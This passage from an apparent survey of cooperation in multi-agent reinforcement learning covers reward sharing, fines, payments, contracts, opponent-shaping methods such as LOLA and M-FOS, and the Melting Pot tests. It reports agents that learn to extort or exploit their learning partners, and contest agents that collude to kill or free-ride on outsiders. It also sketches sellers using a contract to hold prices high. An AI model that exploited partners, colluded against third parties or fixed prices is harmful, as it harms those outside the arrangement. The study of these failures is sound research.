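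Both remedies have drawbacks. Each fine in Harvest cancels the reward from 50 apples, so the group lost much of what it gained from the healthier orchard. Guilt wastes no reward, but it works only if most of the group has it, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as quite exploitable. Both kinds of agent also observe everyone's running total of reward on every step, which is hard to arrange when agents have different owners.

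### Mixed preferences and unequal agents

In the experiments described so far, all agents with a given preference gave it the same weight. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) varied the preferences within a population. It used social value orientation, a measure from psychology that represents an agent's preferred division of rewards as an angle. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets the same as the others' average, and at 90° the others get everything. The observed angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The agent loses w points for each radian between the observed angle and its target.

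In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a target of 90° makes cooperation dominant if the weight w is above about 1.27. With the same weight, a target of 45° removes only greed, as guilt does, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. They drew five agents at random for each episode. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the group's total reward and its equality, where 1 means that all agents earned the same.

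| Targets | Harvest reward | Harvest equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The populations of pure altruists earned a high total reward, but most of it went to a few agents. Most agents did the communal work, and a minority specialised in collecting the apples, since some agents had to eat them for the group to earn any reward.

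McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the better results of the mixed populations, but the evidence in their data is stronger for the effect of a high average target. They didn't train a population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so there is no uniform population to compare with the best mixed ones. At 45°, where they trained both mixed and uniform populations, the difference in reward was small. In Cleanup, a wider spread of targets around a high average had no significant effect on the median agent's reward.

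Comparing rewards is also misleading when some agents can earn more than others. *Fairness over Equality* gives the example of a prisoner whose earlier conviction adds five years to every possible sentence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, this is like subtracting 5 from all of one player's payoffs. If that player exploits the other, it gets −1 and the other gets 0, so a rule that compares raw payoffs would treat the exploiter as the victim.

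In the paper's experiments with a version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and five earned 0.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving. With social value orientation, the low earners used their beams mainly on the high earners, since knocking out a richer agent narrows the gap.

The proposed solution places each agent's running total on a scale from the lowest to the highest value it has reached so far. It can also give fairness more weight for agents with more influence on the environment. Each agent sees only the totals of agents in view, and those agents pass on what they know about the rest. These changes made both kinds of agent more cooperative and removed the targeted attacks, so agents may not need constant access to everyone's rewards.

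The new scale also has a weakness, because it compares an agent's current total with the highest total it has reached, not with what it could have earned. An agent whose total peaked at 1 and is now 1 scores 100%, while an agent whose total has fallen from a peak of 100 to 50 scores 50%. An agent that others have exploited from the start can therefore look better off than its exploiters.

### Who pays for punishment?

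Fines can deter defection without changing how agents value one another's rewards. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can give up c points to fine the other player δ points after seeing that player's move. If δ is above 1 and both players fine every defection, cooperation is dominant.

But punishing also costs the punisher money. In a one-shot game, a fine can't undo a partner's defection, so a selfish player won't spend money to impose one, and a partner that expects this will ignore the threat. In a repeated game, the punisher can recover the cost if the fine makes the partner cooperate later. In a large group, however, everyone benefits from the better behaviour while only the punisher pays for it, which makes punishment another public good. Agents that cooperate but leave the punishing to others are called second-order free-riders.

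One solution is to give agents a bonus for punishing, but this can stop them from learning the task. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier method of this kind in Coins, a game where taking a coin of the partner's colour hurts the partner. Both agents learned to punish every action to earn the bonus, and neither learned to collect coins.

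Their own method uses a fixed rule to decide when to punish. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of a partner's actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. The agent counts an action as a defection if the network gives that action a higher probability than a random guess would, and the fine increases with that probability.

At first the agent fines every defection. It then checks, over successive periods, whether the partner is defecting less. The probability of a fine is 1 minus the share of past periods in which fines failed. For example, if fines failed in six of eight periods, the agent fines a quarter of defections. Periods with almost no defections count as successes.

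Tang and colleagues analysed the five-player public goods game described earlier, in which a player loses 0.4 on each point it contributes. If each of the other four players fines a non-contributor δ, contributing gives the higher payoff when 4δ exceeds 0.4, or δ exceeds 0.1. In their simulations, full cooperation required somewhat larger fines. A fine of 0.3 produced it for every punisher's loss they tested, up to 1.4, but a fine of 0.2 did so only when the punisher lost at most 0.4.

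The method also did well in four sequential games, including Coins and a Stag Hunt. Punishing the right behavior was essential, since the group's reward in Coins fell from 24.6 to almost zero when Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one. These totals leave out the penalties and the reward given up to impose them.

Adapting the probability of punishment made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. It saved money against a partner that always defected, but a partner that keeps defecting despite the fines will eventually escape most of them.

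This keeps the cost of punishment down, but it doesn't solve the second-order problem. The designers' rule determines when agents punish, so the agents don't make that choice. An owner who switched the rule off could still benefit from everyone else's fines.

The rule also doesn't require the punisher to behave well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that always defects could fine its partner 1.5 for defecting. The partner would get 0 by cooperating and −0.5 by defecting, so it would cooperate, and the punisher would collect 4 points each round. The definition of defection also matters. For the two sellers described earlier, the most harmful action is a rival's price cut, so the rule would punish competition.

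### Paying others to cooperate

Payments can have the same effect as fines without destroying reward, and even a selfish agent can gain by offering them. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma offers its partner 1.1 for cooperating but still defects itself. The partner gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The payer gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9, compared with 1 under mutual defection. If both players offer the payment, both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 3.

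Voluntary payments have a weakness: an agent can refuse to pay once its partner has cooperated. It may still learn to pay if it can tell that its payments change how others behave later. Ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty detecting this effect because it credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, and the recipient may take many episodes to learn from a payment.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) solved this in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* with a method called LIO. Each agent has a policy for choosing its actions and a second function that decides how much reward to give others for theirs. The agents play an episode, update their policies using all the rewards they received, and play again. Each agent then adjusts its second function, taking into account how the rewards it gave affected what the recipients learned. It makes the change that would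 have increased its own reward from the environment, minus a penalty for the rewards it gave away.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which one agent must pull a lever, for a penalty of 1, so that another can leave through a door and receive a reward of 10. Independent learners never earn a positive reward in this game. LIO agents consistently found the best outcome, and in Cleanup they came close to the best division of labour. Yang and colleagues also proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if they can calculate the exact effect of the rewards they give each other.

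An agent using LIO must observe or estimate the other agents' observations, actions and rewards, and it must take into account that they are learning from rewards. The rewards that agents give each other aren't true transfers, because the recipient's policy trains on the extra reward but the giver's policy doesn't train on the deduction for giving it. That deduction affects only the function that sets these rewards.

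A payment that is large enough may become too small when rewards change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* illustrates this with MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value x. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, x must be at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. The minimum is 1 for the payoffs used here, but multiplying all the payoffs by ten raises it to 10, even though the dilemma is the same.

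In the paper's experiments, the rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated during training. Cooperation among agents using MATE fell sharply in almost every case, sometimes below that of ordinary independent learners. LIO's performance held up in a four-player version of Coins but got worse in the other games.

Inequity aversion also did badly, but for the Prisoner's Dilemma a simpler explanation is that the guilt weight was too low. The experiment used a weight of 0.05, as Hughes and colleagues had in their games, but its payoffs required a weight above 1/3 to remove greed. That threshold is (T − R)/(T − S), so multiplying all payoffs by the same factor doesn't change it.

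The paper's alternative, DRIVE, bases payments on differences in reward. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The reporting agent adds this difference to its training reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. If a defector reports 4 and its victim has averaged 0, the difference is −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and the victim with 4. Swapping the defector's payoff (T) with the victim's (S) makes cooperation dominant at any reward scale. DRIVE agents kept cooperating as rewards changed, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero.

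DRIVE depends on honest reports and on agents applying the adjustment to themselves. A false reply can penalise an innocent neighbour, and if nobody follows the protocol, the agents return to ordinary independent learning. The theory also assumes that the agents are alike. If one agent earns more than another when both cooperate, DRIVE can penalise it for the difference.

### Binding contracts

A contract fixes the payments before anyone acts. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree that a lone defector will pay the cooperator x. The defector then gets 4 − x instead of 4, and the cooperator gets x instead of 0. Cooperation is dominant if x is above 1. With x at 1.5, the payoffs are the same as in the table's last row, but under the contract neither player can withhold the payment.

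Both players should sign, since each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it. A player who signs when the other refuses is no worse off than before. This is a big advantage over reward sharing, where a player who adopts it alone gets 0.

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) extended the idea to Markov games. One agent proposes a contract that specifies payments for particular states and actions, and possibly a fee for signing. If all the others accept, the payments apply for the rest of the game; otherwise, the agents play the original game.

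They proved that, if agents observe the full state and can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onwards, which rules out empty threats. The proof works because the proposer can keep the entire gain from cooperation, so it does best by maximizing that gain. It can set a penalty large enough to deter any departure from the best joint policy, and collect the others' gains through the signing fee.

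The result can be very unfair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer could require its partner to transfer almost 2 points for signing. The partner would still get slightly more than the 1 point it would get without a contract, and the proposer would get almost 5. A designer can prevent this by limiting transfers, but that may lower the total reward. The guarantee can also fail when several agents can make proposals, because one may accept a lower total to bargain from a stronger position later.

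Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, the others could give an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, an agent could owe up to 10 points for picking an apple with few other apples nearby. In a traffic game, an ambulance lost 100 points per step, while the cars in front lost only 1. The ambulance could give the cars points to let it through, because they would never agree to wait without compensation.

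Ordinary deep reinforcement learning handled contracts well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but struggled in Cleanup with four or eight agents, because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues first trained the agents on random contracts, then taught them what to propose and accept. In Harvest, Cleanup and the traffic game, this method generally matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents. It also did much better than selfish learning, except in Harvest with two agents, where the map was large enough for selfish agents to stay out of each other's way.

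These experiments leave out the two hardest parts of real contracts. The researchers decided in advance what a contract could cover, and the software changed the agents' rewards automatically, so no agent could break a contract. Without automatic enforcement, someone would have to detect that an agent had picked the wrong apple and penalize it.

Language models can write their own contracts. In *CoopEval*, models proposed contracts, voted on them and then decided whether to accept the winner. On a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation, their average payoff rose from 0.07 without a mechanism to 0.80 with contracts. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, with large differences between games. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*,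 Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested contracts ranging from computer code to ordinary language in a game of bargaining and navigation, and found that they can improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieves.

The two sellers could also use a contract, in which the buyers would have no say, to keep their prices at 16. If the contract requires a seller that undercuts its rival to pay the rival more than 200, charging 16 is the dominant strategy for both.

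## Experiments in which agents shape each other's learning

Unlike fines, payments and contracts, opponent shaping changes how an agent learns without changing the rewards. The agent takes into account that its own behaviour affects what its partner learns. This can give a selfish agent a reason to repay its partner's cooperation, because the partner will then learn to cooperate more. It can also give a selfish agent a reason to train its partner to behave in ways the agent can exploit.

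### Looking one step ahead

An independent learner moves its policy in whatever direction raises its own return, as if its partner's policy were fixed. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two players' policies, V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. With step size δ, the first agent's update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed that the agent should instead maximise the return it will get after its partner's next update. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the partner is an independent learner with step size η, so that θ₂ is about to change by η∇₂V₂. For small steps, this gives

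θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent gains from a change in its partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy changes the direction of the partner's learning. Together they push the agent towards policies that lead its partner to learn behaviour that benefits the agent.

If each policy is a single probability of cooperating, the extra term is zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The partner always gains by cooperating less, whatever the agent does, so the agent needs a policy with memory to change what the partner learns.

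Suppose an agent cooperates with probability a after its partner cooperated and b after its partner defected, while the partner cooperates in a fraction q of rounds. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. The slope of the partner's average payoff in q is then 3(a − b) − 1, so the partner learns to cooperate if a exceeds b by more than 1/3.

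An independent learner with this policy lowers both a and b, because it loses points by cooperating. LOLA adds 3η(3 − a + b) to the slope for a and subtracts the same amount from the slope for b. If a, b and q all start at 0.5 and η is 0.2, the slope for a changes from −0.5 to 1.3, and the slope for b from −0.5 to −2.3. The agent therefore learns to reward cooperation and punish defection, and ends up playing tit-for-tat, with a at 1 and b at 0.

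However, the update does not ensure that the repayment is fair. Once the partner always cooperates, the agent earns 4 − a, so the less it repays, the more it earns. Lowering η from 0.2 to 0.14 is enough to turn tit-for-tat into extortion, at least when only one agent is shaping the other. At the lower setting, a settles at about 0.62, which is almost exactly the extortionate policy described earlier, in which one player gains about three times as much as the other.

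### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Adding 3 to each payoff, which doesn't affect the incentives, gives 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Each agent's policy was a set of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

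Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged 1.02 points per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94. By the paper's measure, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for independent learners. Far fewer than 21% of the independent pairs could have been cooperating, since cooperation at that rate would have raised their average to about 1.2. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, LOLA's average fell to 1.83.

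Unlike reward sharing, LOLA also gives an agent a selfish reason to adopt it. In a separate comparison, switching from independent learning to LOLA raised an agent's score from 1.01 to 1.72 when its partner was an independent learner, and from 1.46 to 1.96 when its partner used LOLA.

These experiments gave each agent its partner's exact policy. To see how much this mattered, Foerster and colleagues used Coins, also called the Coin Game, where taking a coin of the partner's colour hurts the partner. An agent that picked up coins indiscriminately would take its own colour half the time. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's networks, but only about 60% of the time when they had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour. Most of the cooperation therefore depended on information that a competitor is unlikely to share.

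LOLA also assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. The mistake did little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma but much more in a version of Chicken tested in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022). In that game, a player gains 1 point by going straight while the other swerves, and both lose 100 points if they crash. LOLA agents tended to go straight after a single update, to teach the other to swerve. They earned 0.94 points per round against independent learners, which swerved, but averaged −85.96 against each other, which means they crashed about 86% of the time.

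### A game over games

LOLA looks only one update ahead. Lu and colleagues wanted an agent that could plan over its partner's whole course of learning without a formula for how the partner learns. Their method, M-FOS, treats the learning process as a game.

Each step of this outer game is a complete episode of the inner game, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The M-FOS agent chooses its policy for the next episode based on the policies both players used in the last one, while its partner updates its own policy in its usual way. After 100 episodes, a new outer game begins with a new partner. The M-FOS agent learns to maximise its total reward over all 100 episodes, so it can give up points early on if that leads its partner to play in ways that earn the agent more later.

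The table shows the average points per round that each row's agent earned against each column's agent, again with 3 added to the payoffs.

| | Against M-FOS | Against an independent learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 1.99 | 2.49 | 2.27 |
| Independent learner | 0.86 | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| LOLA | 0.91 | 1.70 | 1.91 |

Against both other methods, M-FOS scored more than the 2 points given for mutual cooperation, while its opponents scored less than the 1 point given for mutual defection. Against the independent learner, it played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating reliably, then alternated between extortion and outright defection. The learner changed its policy in small steps, so it kept cooperating for a while each time M-FOS defected.

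This trick doesn't work against a partner that immediately finds the best response to M-FOS's next policy. Against such a partner, M-FOS learned a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged 2.29 points.

Two M-FOS agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat with each other. They trained at first only against independent learners, then increasingly against each other. Each agent maximised only its own reward throughout. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise reports that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit independent learners but learns to reciprocate when trained against itself. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models with a related method and also got exploitation in some games and cooperation in others.

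Even the choice of optimiser can affect whether agents cooperate. Lu and colleagues searched for M-FOS policies with a genetic algorithm and with PPO, and reported the better score for each pairing. M-FOS exploited LOLA by 2.27 to 0.91 when trained with the genetic algorithm, but with PPO the two agents cooperated and scored 1.97 and 1.98.

How far ahead the agent plans also affects how its partner fares. LOLA, which looks one step ahead, beat the independent learner by a modest margin, and both did better than under mutual defection. M-FOS planned over 100 episodes and left its partner worse off than if both had always defected. Cooperation between two copies of a shaping agent therefore doesn't show that the agent is safe. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes M-FOS among its case studies.

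M-FOS also has demanding requirements. It had access to its partner's policy in the matrix games, and in every game it had to train against many fresh copies of a learning partner. In the Coin Game it observed only its partner's behaviour, but still scored 44 points against a PPO agent, which scored −25. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored about 21 each.

### Why mutual extortion can become cooperation

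When agents that learn to extort their partners play each other, they learn to cooperate. This is surprising because two extortioners with fixed policies end up defecting.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for shaping a partner's learning that needs neither the partner's policy nor its learning rule. The agent remembers many episodes in a row and can infer from them how its partner is changing. The method also corrects a flaw in M-FOS, which gives too much weight to the reward from the current episode. This can obscure an action's effect on the partner's learning, which is small because the partner usually learns from a batch of games. In a batch of 100, an action in one game has only about a hundredth of the influence it would have if the partner learned from that game alone.

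In their explanation for the cooperation, an agent first learns to extort independent learners. This moves it away from constant defection, since an extortioner has to reward some cooperation to get any. When two such agents meet, each one's policy rewards the other for cooperating more. Because both are still learning, they respond to this incentive instead of waiting for each other forever.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that the same process can occur without a mechanism designed for shaping. Their agents kept the full history of the current 100-round game in memory. They played half their games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed policies. Their input didn't identify which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer their partner's behavior during the game and adapt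 to it.

Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents learned to defect if Weis and colleagues told them at the start who their partner was, or if they trained only with other learning agents. Both the variety of partners and the need to identify them seem essential to cooperation.

Weis and colleagues then tested the steps separately. They trained an agent against the fixed policies alone, froze it, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its tendency to adapt during the game. When two of these extorting agents trained together, both became more cooperative.

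This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the frozen agent shows that mutual extortion leads to cooperation only if both sides can still learn. A company that deploys an agent usually stops updating it, or updates it only occasionally, while other people can go on training against it. An agent that adapts to its partner within a conversation or a game could then be extorted by a partner that has practised on it.

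### Repaying good fortune

LOLA also can't be used on large networks because its computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters, as *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* notes. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) reduced opponent shaping to a small change in ordinary policy training.

Methods such as PPO make an action more or less likely according to its advantage, meaning how much better or worse it turned out than the agent expected. Write A₁(t) and A₂(t) for the two players' advantages at step t. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) in the first agent's update with

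A₁(t) + βγ[Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)]A₂(t),

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k, and β sets the strength of the shaping.

The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done recently. If the sum is positive, the extra term favours actions that help the partner and discourages actions that hurt the partner. If the sum is negative, the term does the opposite.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and β be 1, and suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. If the agent's last two advantages were both +1, the sum is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The modified advantage is then −1 + 0.9 × 1.71 × 3, or about 3.6, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If its last two advantages were both −1, the modified advantage is about −5.6, and the agent becomes less likely to help.

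Duque and colleagues derived this rule by assuming that the partner maximises its own return and chooses actions more often the more valuable they are to it. When the partner does something that helps the agent, the agent benefits if that action becomes more valuable to the partner, because the partner will then choose it more often. The agent can raise the action's value by treating the partner well afterwards. Duque and colleagues also proved that LOLA's extra term can take a similar form under certain conditions.

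In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with each other and with partners that always cooperate, and partners that always defect couldn't exploit them.

Duque and colleagues also tested a bargaining game in which two agents simultaneously bid between 0 and 5 for each item. Suppose there are two items, and each agent values a different one at 5 and the other at 1. If both agents bid 5 for everything, they split each item and get 3 points each. If each bids 5 for its favourite and 1 for the other item, each gets about 4.3. PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents with shared rewards bid sensibly with each other but kept doing so when a selfish partner exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted a partner that always bid 5.

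The method uses the partner's advantages during training, so it requires information about the partner's rewards. A designer who trains both agents can easily provide this. The finished policy doesn't need it, but a company training an agent this way against a competitor's system would have to estimate the rewards of the competitor's agent.

### Shaping in larger groups

Most of these experiments have only two players. Duque and colleagues also used a seven-player orchard from the Melting Pot collection, testing five copies of the trained agent alongside two exploiters. On a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is an agent trained to exploit the others, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63 and the next best method averaged 0.94. Advantage Alignment's score comes from the best of ten training runs, so it doesn't measure how well the method usually performs.

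*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy that has five companies and three investors by default. Companies can spend capital on reducing climate risk, which benefits all of them, and investors choose which companies to fund. The simulation's original settings produced little conflict between private and common interests, so the researchers made climate spending 70 times as effective to create a dilemma.

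Advantage Alignment agents ended up with more total wealth than PPO agents, even when the PPO investors had a strong extra incentive to fund responsible companies. In another test, PPO agents that maximised the group's total reward stopped finding the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment kept finding it in groups of up to ten agents.

The reason for the success is less clear. One would expect selfish companies in a social dilemma to spend too little on the common good, but the PPO companies spent more than the Advantage Alignment companies and reached about the same final climate risk. The Advantage Alignment companies did better because they spent at the right times and shared the cost, which looks at least as much like better coordination as less free-riding.

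The training setup may also have made cooperation easier. All the Advantage Alignment companies shared one network and all the investors shared another, so each agent learned alongside copies of itself. The researchers trained PPO without shared networks because sharing hurt its performance.

Advantage Alignment has a bias towards cooperation early in training. An agent's estimates of future reward lag behind its improving policy, so its results are better than expected and its recent advantages are positive on average. The method's extra term then pushes it to help everyone. That term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, so it can't move agents out once they are stuck there. Some of the method's success may therefore come from a temporary estimation error that steers agents away from bad equilibria before they settle.

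In a group, the formula adds up the advantages of all the other agents and multiplies them by the same sum of the agent's own past advantages. If one neighbour strips the orchard, the extra term trains the agent to act against all the others, including those who held back. Grim trigger has the same drawback in a large public goods game.

### Cooperation from an agent's own rewards

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, tried to avoid the need for a partner's rewards altogether. Their agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action, and then asks what it would get itself if the two players swapped places. If a is the agent's action, b its partner's, and b̂(a) the predicted response to a, the agent values its action in state s at

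Q(s, a, b) + αQ(s, b̂(a), a).

Both terms use the agent's own estimates of value. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is the better choice when α is above 1/3, the same threshold as for reward sharing. The two players can have different payoffs, but they must have the same actions and broadly the same incentives, so an agent that harvests fish can't learn much this way about a partner that sells nets.

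Like reward sharing, the method also leaves the agent open to exploitation. Against a PPO agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used in earlier sections, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 points and its partner 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore trained a second, hostile policy by subtracting the extra term instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then goes back to cooperating.

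With this switch, the combined score with a PPO partner reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both agents started learning at the same time. A pair of PPO agents scored 2. The PPO partner used an ordinary selfish algorithm and learned to cooperate only because the other agent made defecting less rewarding than cooperating.

This is an impressive result, but PPO was the only learning partner Morri and colleagues tested the switch against. They didn't try an agent such as M-FOS, which could learn how much it can take before the total passes the threshold. The method also works only for two players, where it is obvious whom to punish.

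Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup. Two PPO agents together earned 14 points, a PPO agent and the switching agent earned 16, and a PPO agent and the purely cooperative agent earned 18. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The switching agent fired its beam about twice as often as the cooperative one, and every hit removed the only other agent that could clean the river.

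## Tests with unfamiliar agents and with people

In most experiments so far, researchers scored agents with the partners they had trained with. These scores are weak evidence of how the agents would do with strangers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that always cooperate earn as much together as two that play tit-for-tat, but a partner that always defects can exploit an agent that always cooperates in every round and one that plays tit-for-tat only once. The scores don't show this difference if each kind of agent plays only with its own kind.

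Agents can also fail with strangers who mean well, like the separately trained concert-goers who had learned different ideas of fairness.

### The Melting Pot protocol

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* with the example of a self-driving car manufacturer. The manufacturer can't choose the other drivers and doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to cope in either case.

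The Melting Pot test suite separates a game from the agents in it. The substrate is the game itself, including the map, objects and rules. The focal population is the group of agents under test, and the background population consists of agents whose habits the researchers chose in advance. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population. Designers can train focal agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents meet the background population only in the test, when they can no longer train. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with 2 to 16 players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the ability being tested "social generalisation" because the agents meet unfamiliar players in a familiar physical world.

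Leibo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce the background agents too. They rewarded each agent directly for the habit they wanted, then used short scripts to combine habits. One agent in Clean Up, for example, cleans the river only if others are cleaning.

In "resident" scenarios, focal agents are in the majority, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In "visitor" scenarios, they are in the minority and have to adapt to the majority's conventions. The score is the average return of the focal agents only. On most scenarios, it is scaled so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and an "exploiter", an agent trained on that scenario, gets 1.

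The test draws each focal agent independently from the trained population, which penalises a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents learn to play Clean Up together, and two always clean while five always pick apples. If the test draws seven players at random from this population, with repeats allowed, there is a 9% chance that none of them cleans. Another kind of scenario fills every place with copies of one agent, to test what happens if everyone behaves like that agent. All seven agents would fail it, because copies of a cleaner would never pick an apple, and copies of an apple picker would leave the river too dirty for apples to grow.

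### Selfish and prosocial training

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms. They trained each on agents' own rewards. Except in zero-sum games, they also trained a "prosocial" version of each on rewards shared by the whole group.

Overall, the prosocial agents did worse in the tests than the selfish ones. In the Stag Hunt and a version of the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, prosocial versions of two algorithms scored about as well as the selfish versions during training, but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. But in Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random, because selfish agents didn't learn to maintain the river. An agent that does well across the suite would therefore have to be selfish with some partners and generous with others.

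Leibo and colleagues also measured how visitors affected the background agents, which usually earned higher returns when the visitors were prosocial. These higher returns aren't always a sign of healthy cooperation. In Chicken, prosocial visitors greatly raised the background agents' average return but made their individual returns slightly less equal, probably because only some background agents found a visitor to exploit.

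These comparisons are more reliable across the whole suite than for any single game, because each version of an algorithm had only one training run per substrate.

### Winning by recognising your own side

In 2023, a public contest used four Melting Pot substrates. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which had 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

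The winning team used no machine learning in its agents. It wrote separate rules for each game, including ways for its agents to recognise one another. In Territory: Rooms, players earn rewards by claiming walls and can eliminate one another. The team's agents began by turning around and firing their claiming beams in a set sequence. They took any neighbour that didn't do the same to be an outsider and attacked it if they could reach it.

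In Clean Up, the winner's agents first lined up along the west wall. After 35 steps, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others at the wall only picked apples. A cleaner switched to picking apples if it had recently seen enough other players in the water (two or three, depending on its role). This divides the labour efficiently, but it also lets the agents leave the cleaning to strangers.

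In a berry-planting game, another of the top six teams planned to have its agents turn blue, an unpopular colour, so that they wouldn't attack each other. But the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day, so it did badly in that game.

Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents with low returns, especially if the teams had used hand-written rules. In one recording, two focal agents kill the only background agent and then share the territory. In another, focal agents form a line to identify each other, start cleaning so that a background agent will reciprocate, and then switch to eating apples while the other agent cleans. By the definition used here, the first case is collusion, because the two agents cooperate at an outsider's expense. The contest was meant to measure cooperation with strangers, but its score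 counted only the focal agents' rewards.

Averaging scores across games also hid how uneven the top two teams' results were. Both did extremely well in a few substrates and very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams on each substrate separately and used several measures of welfare.

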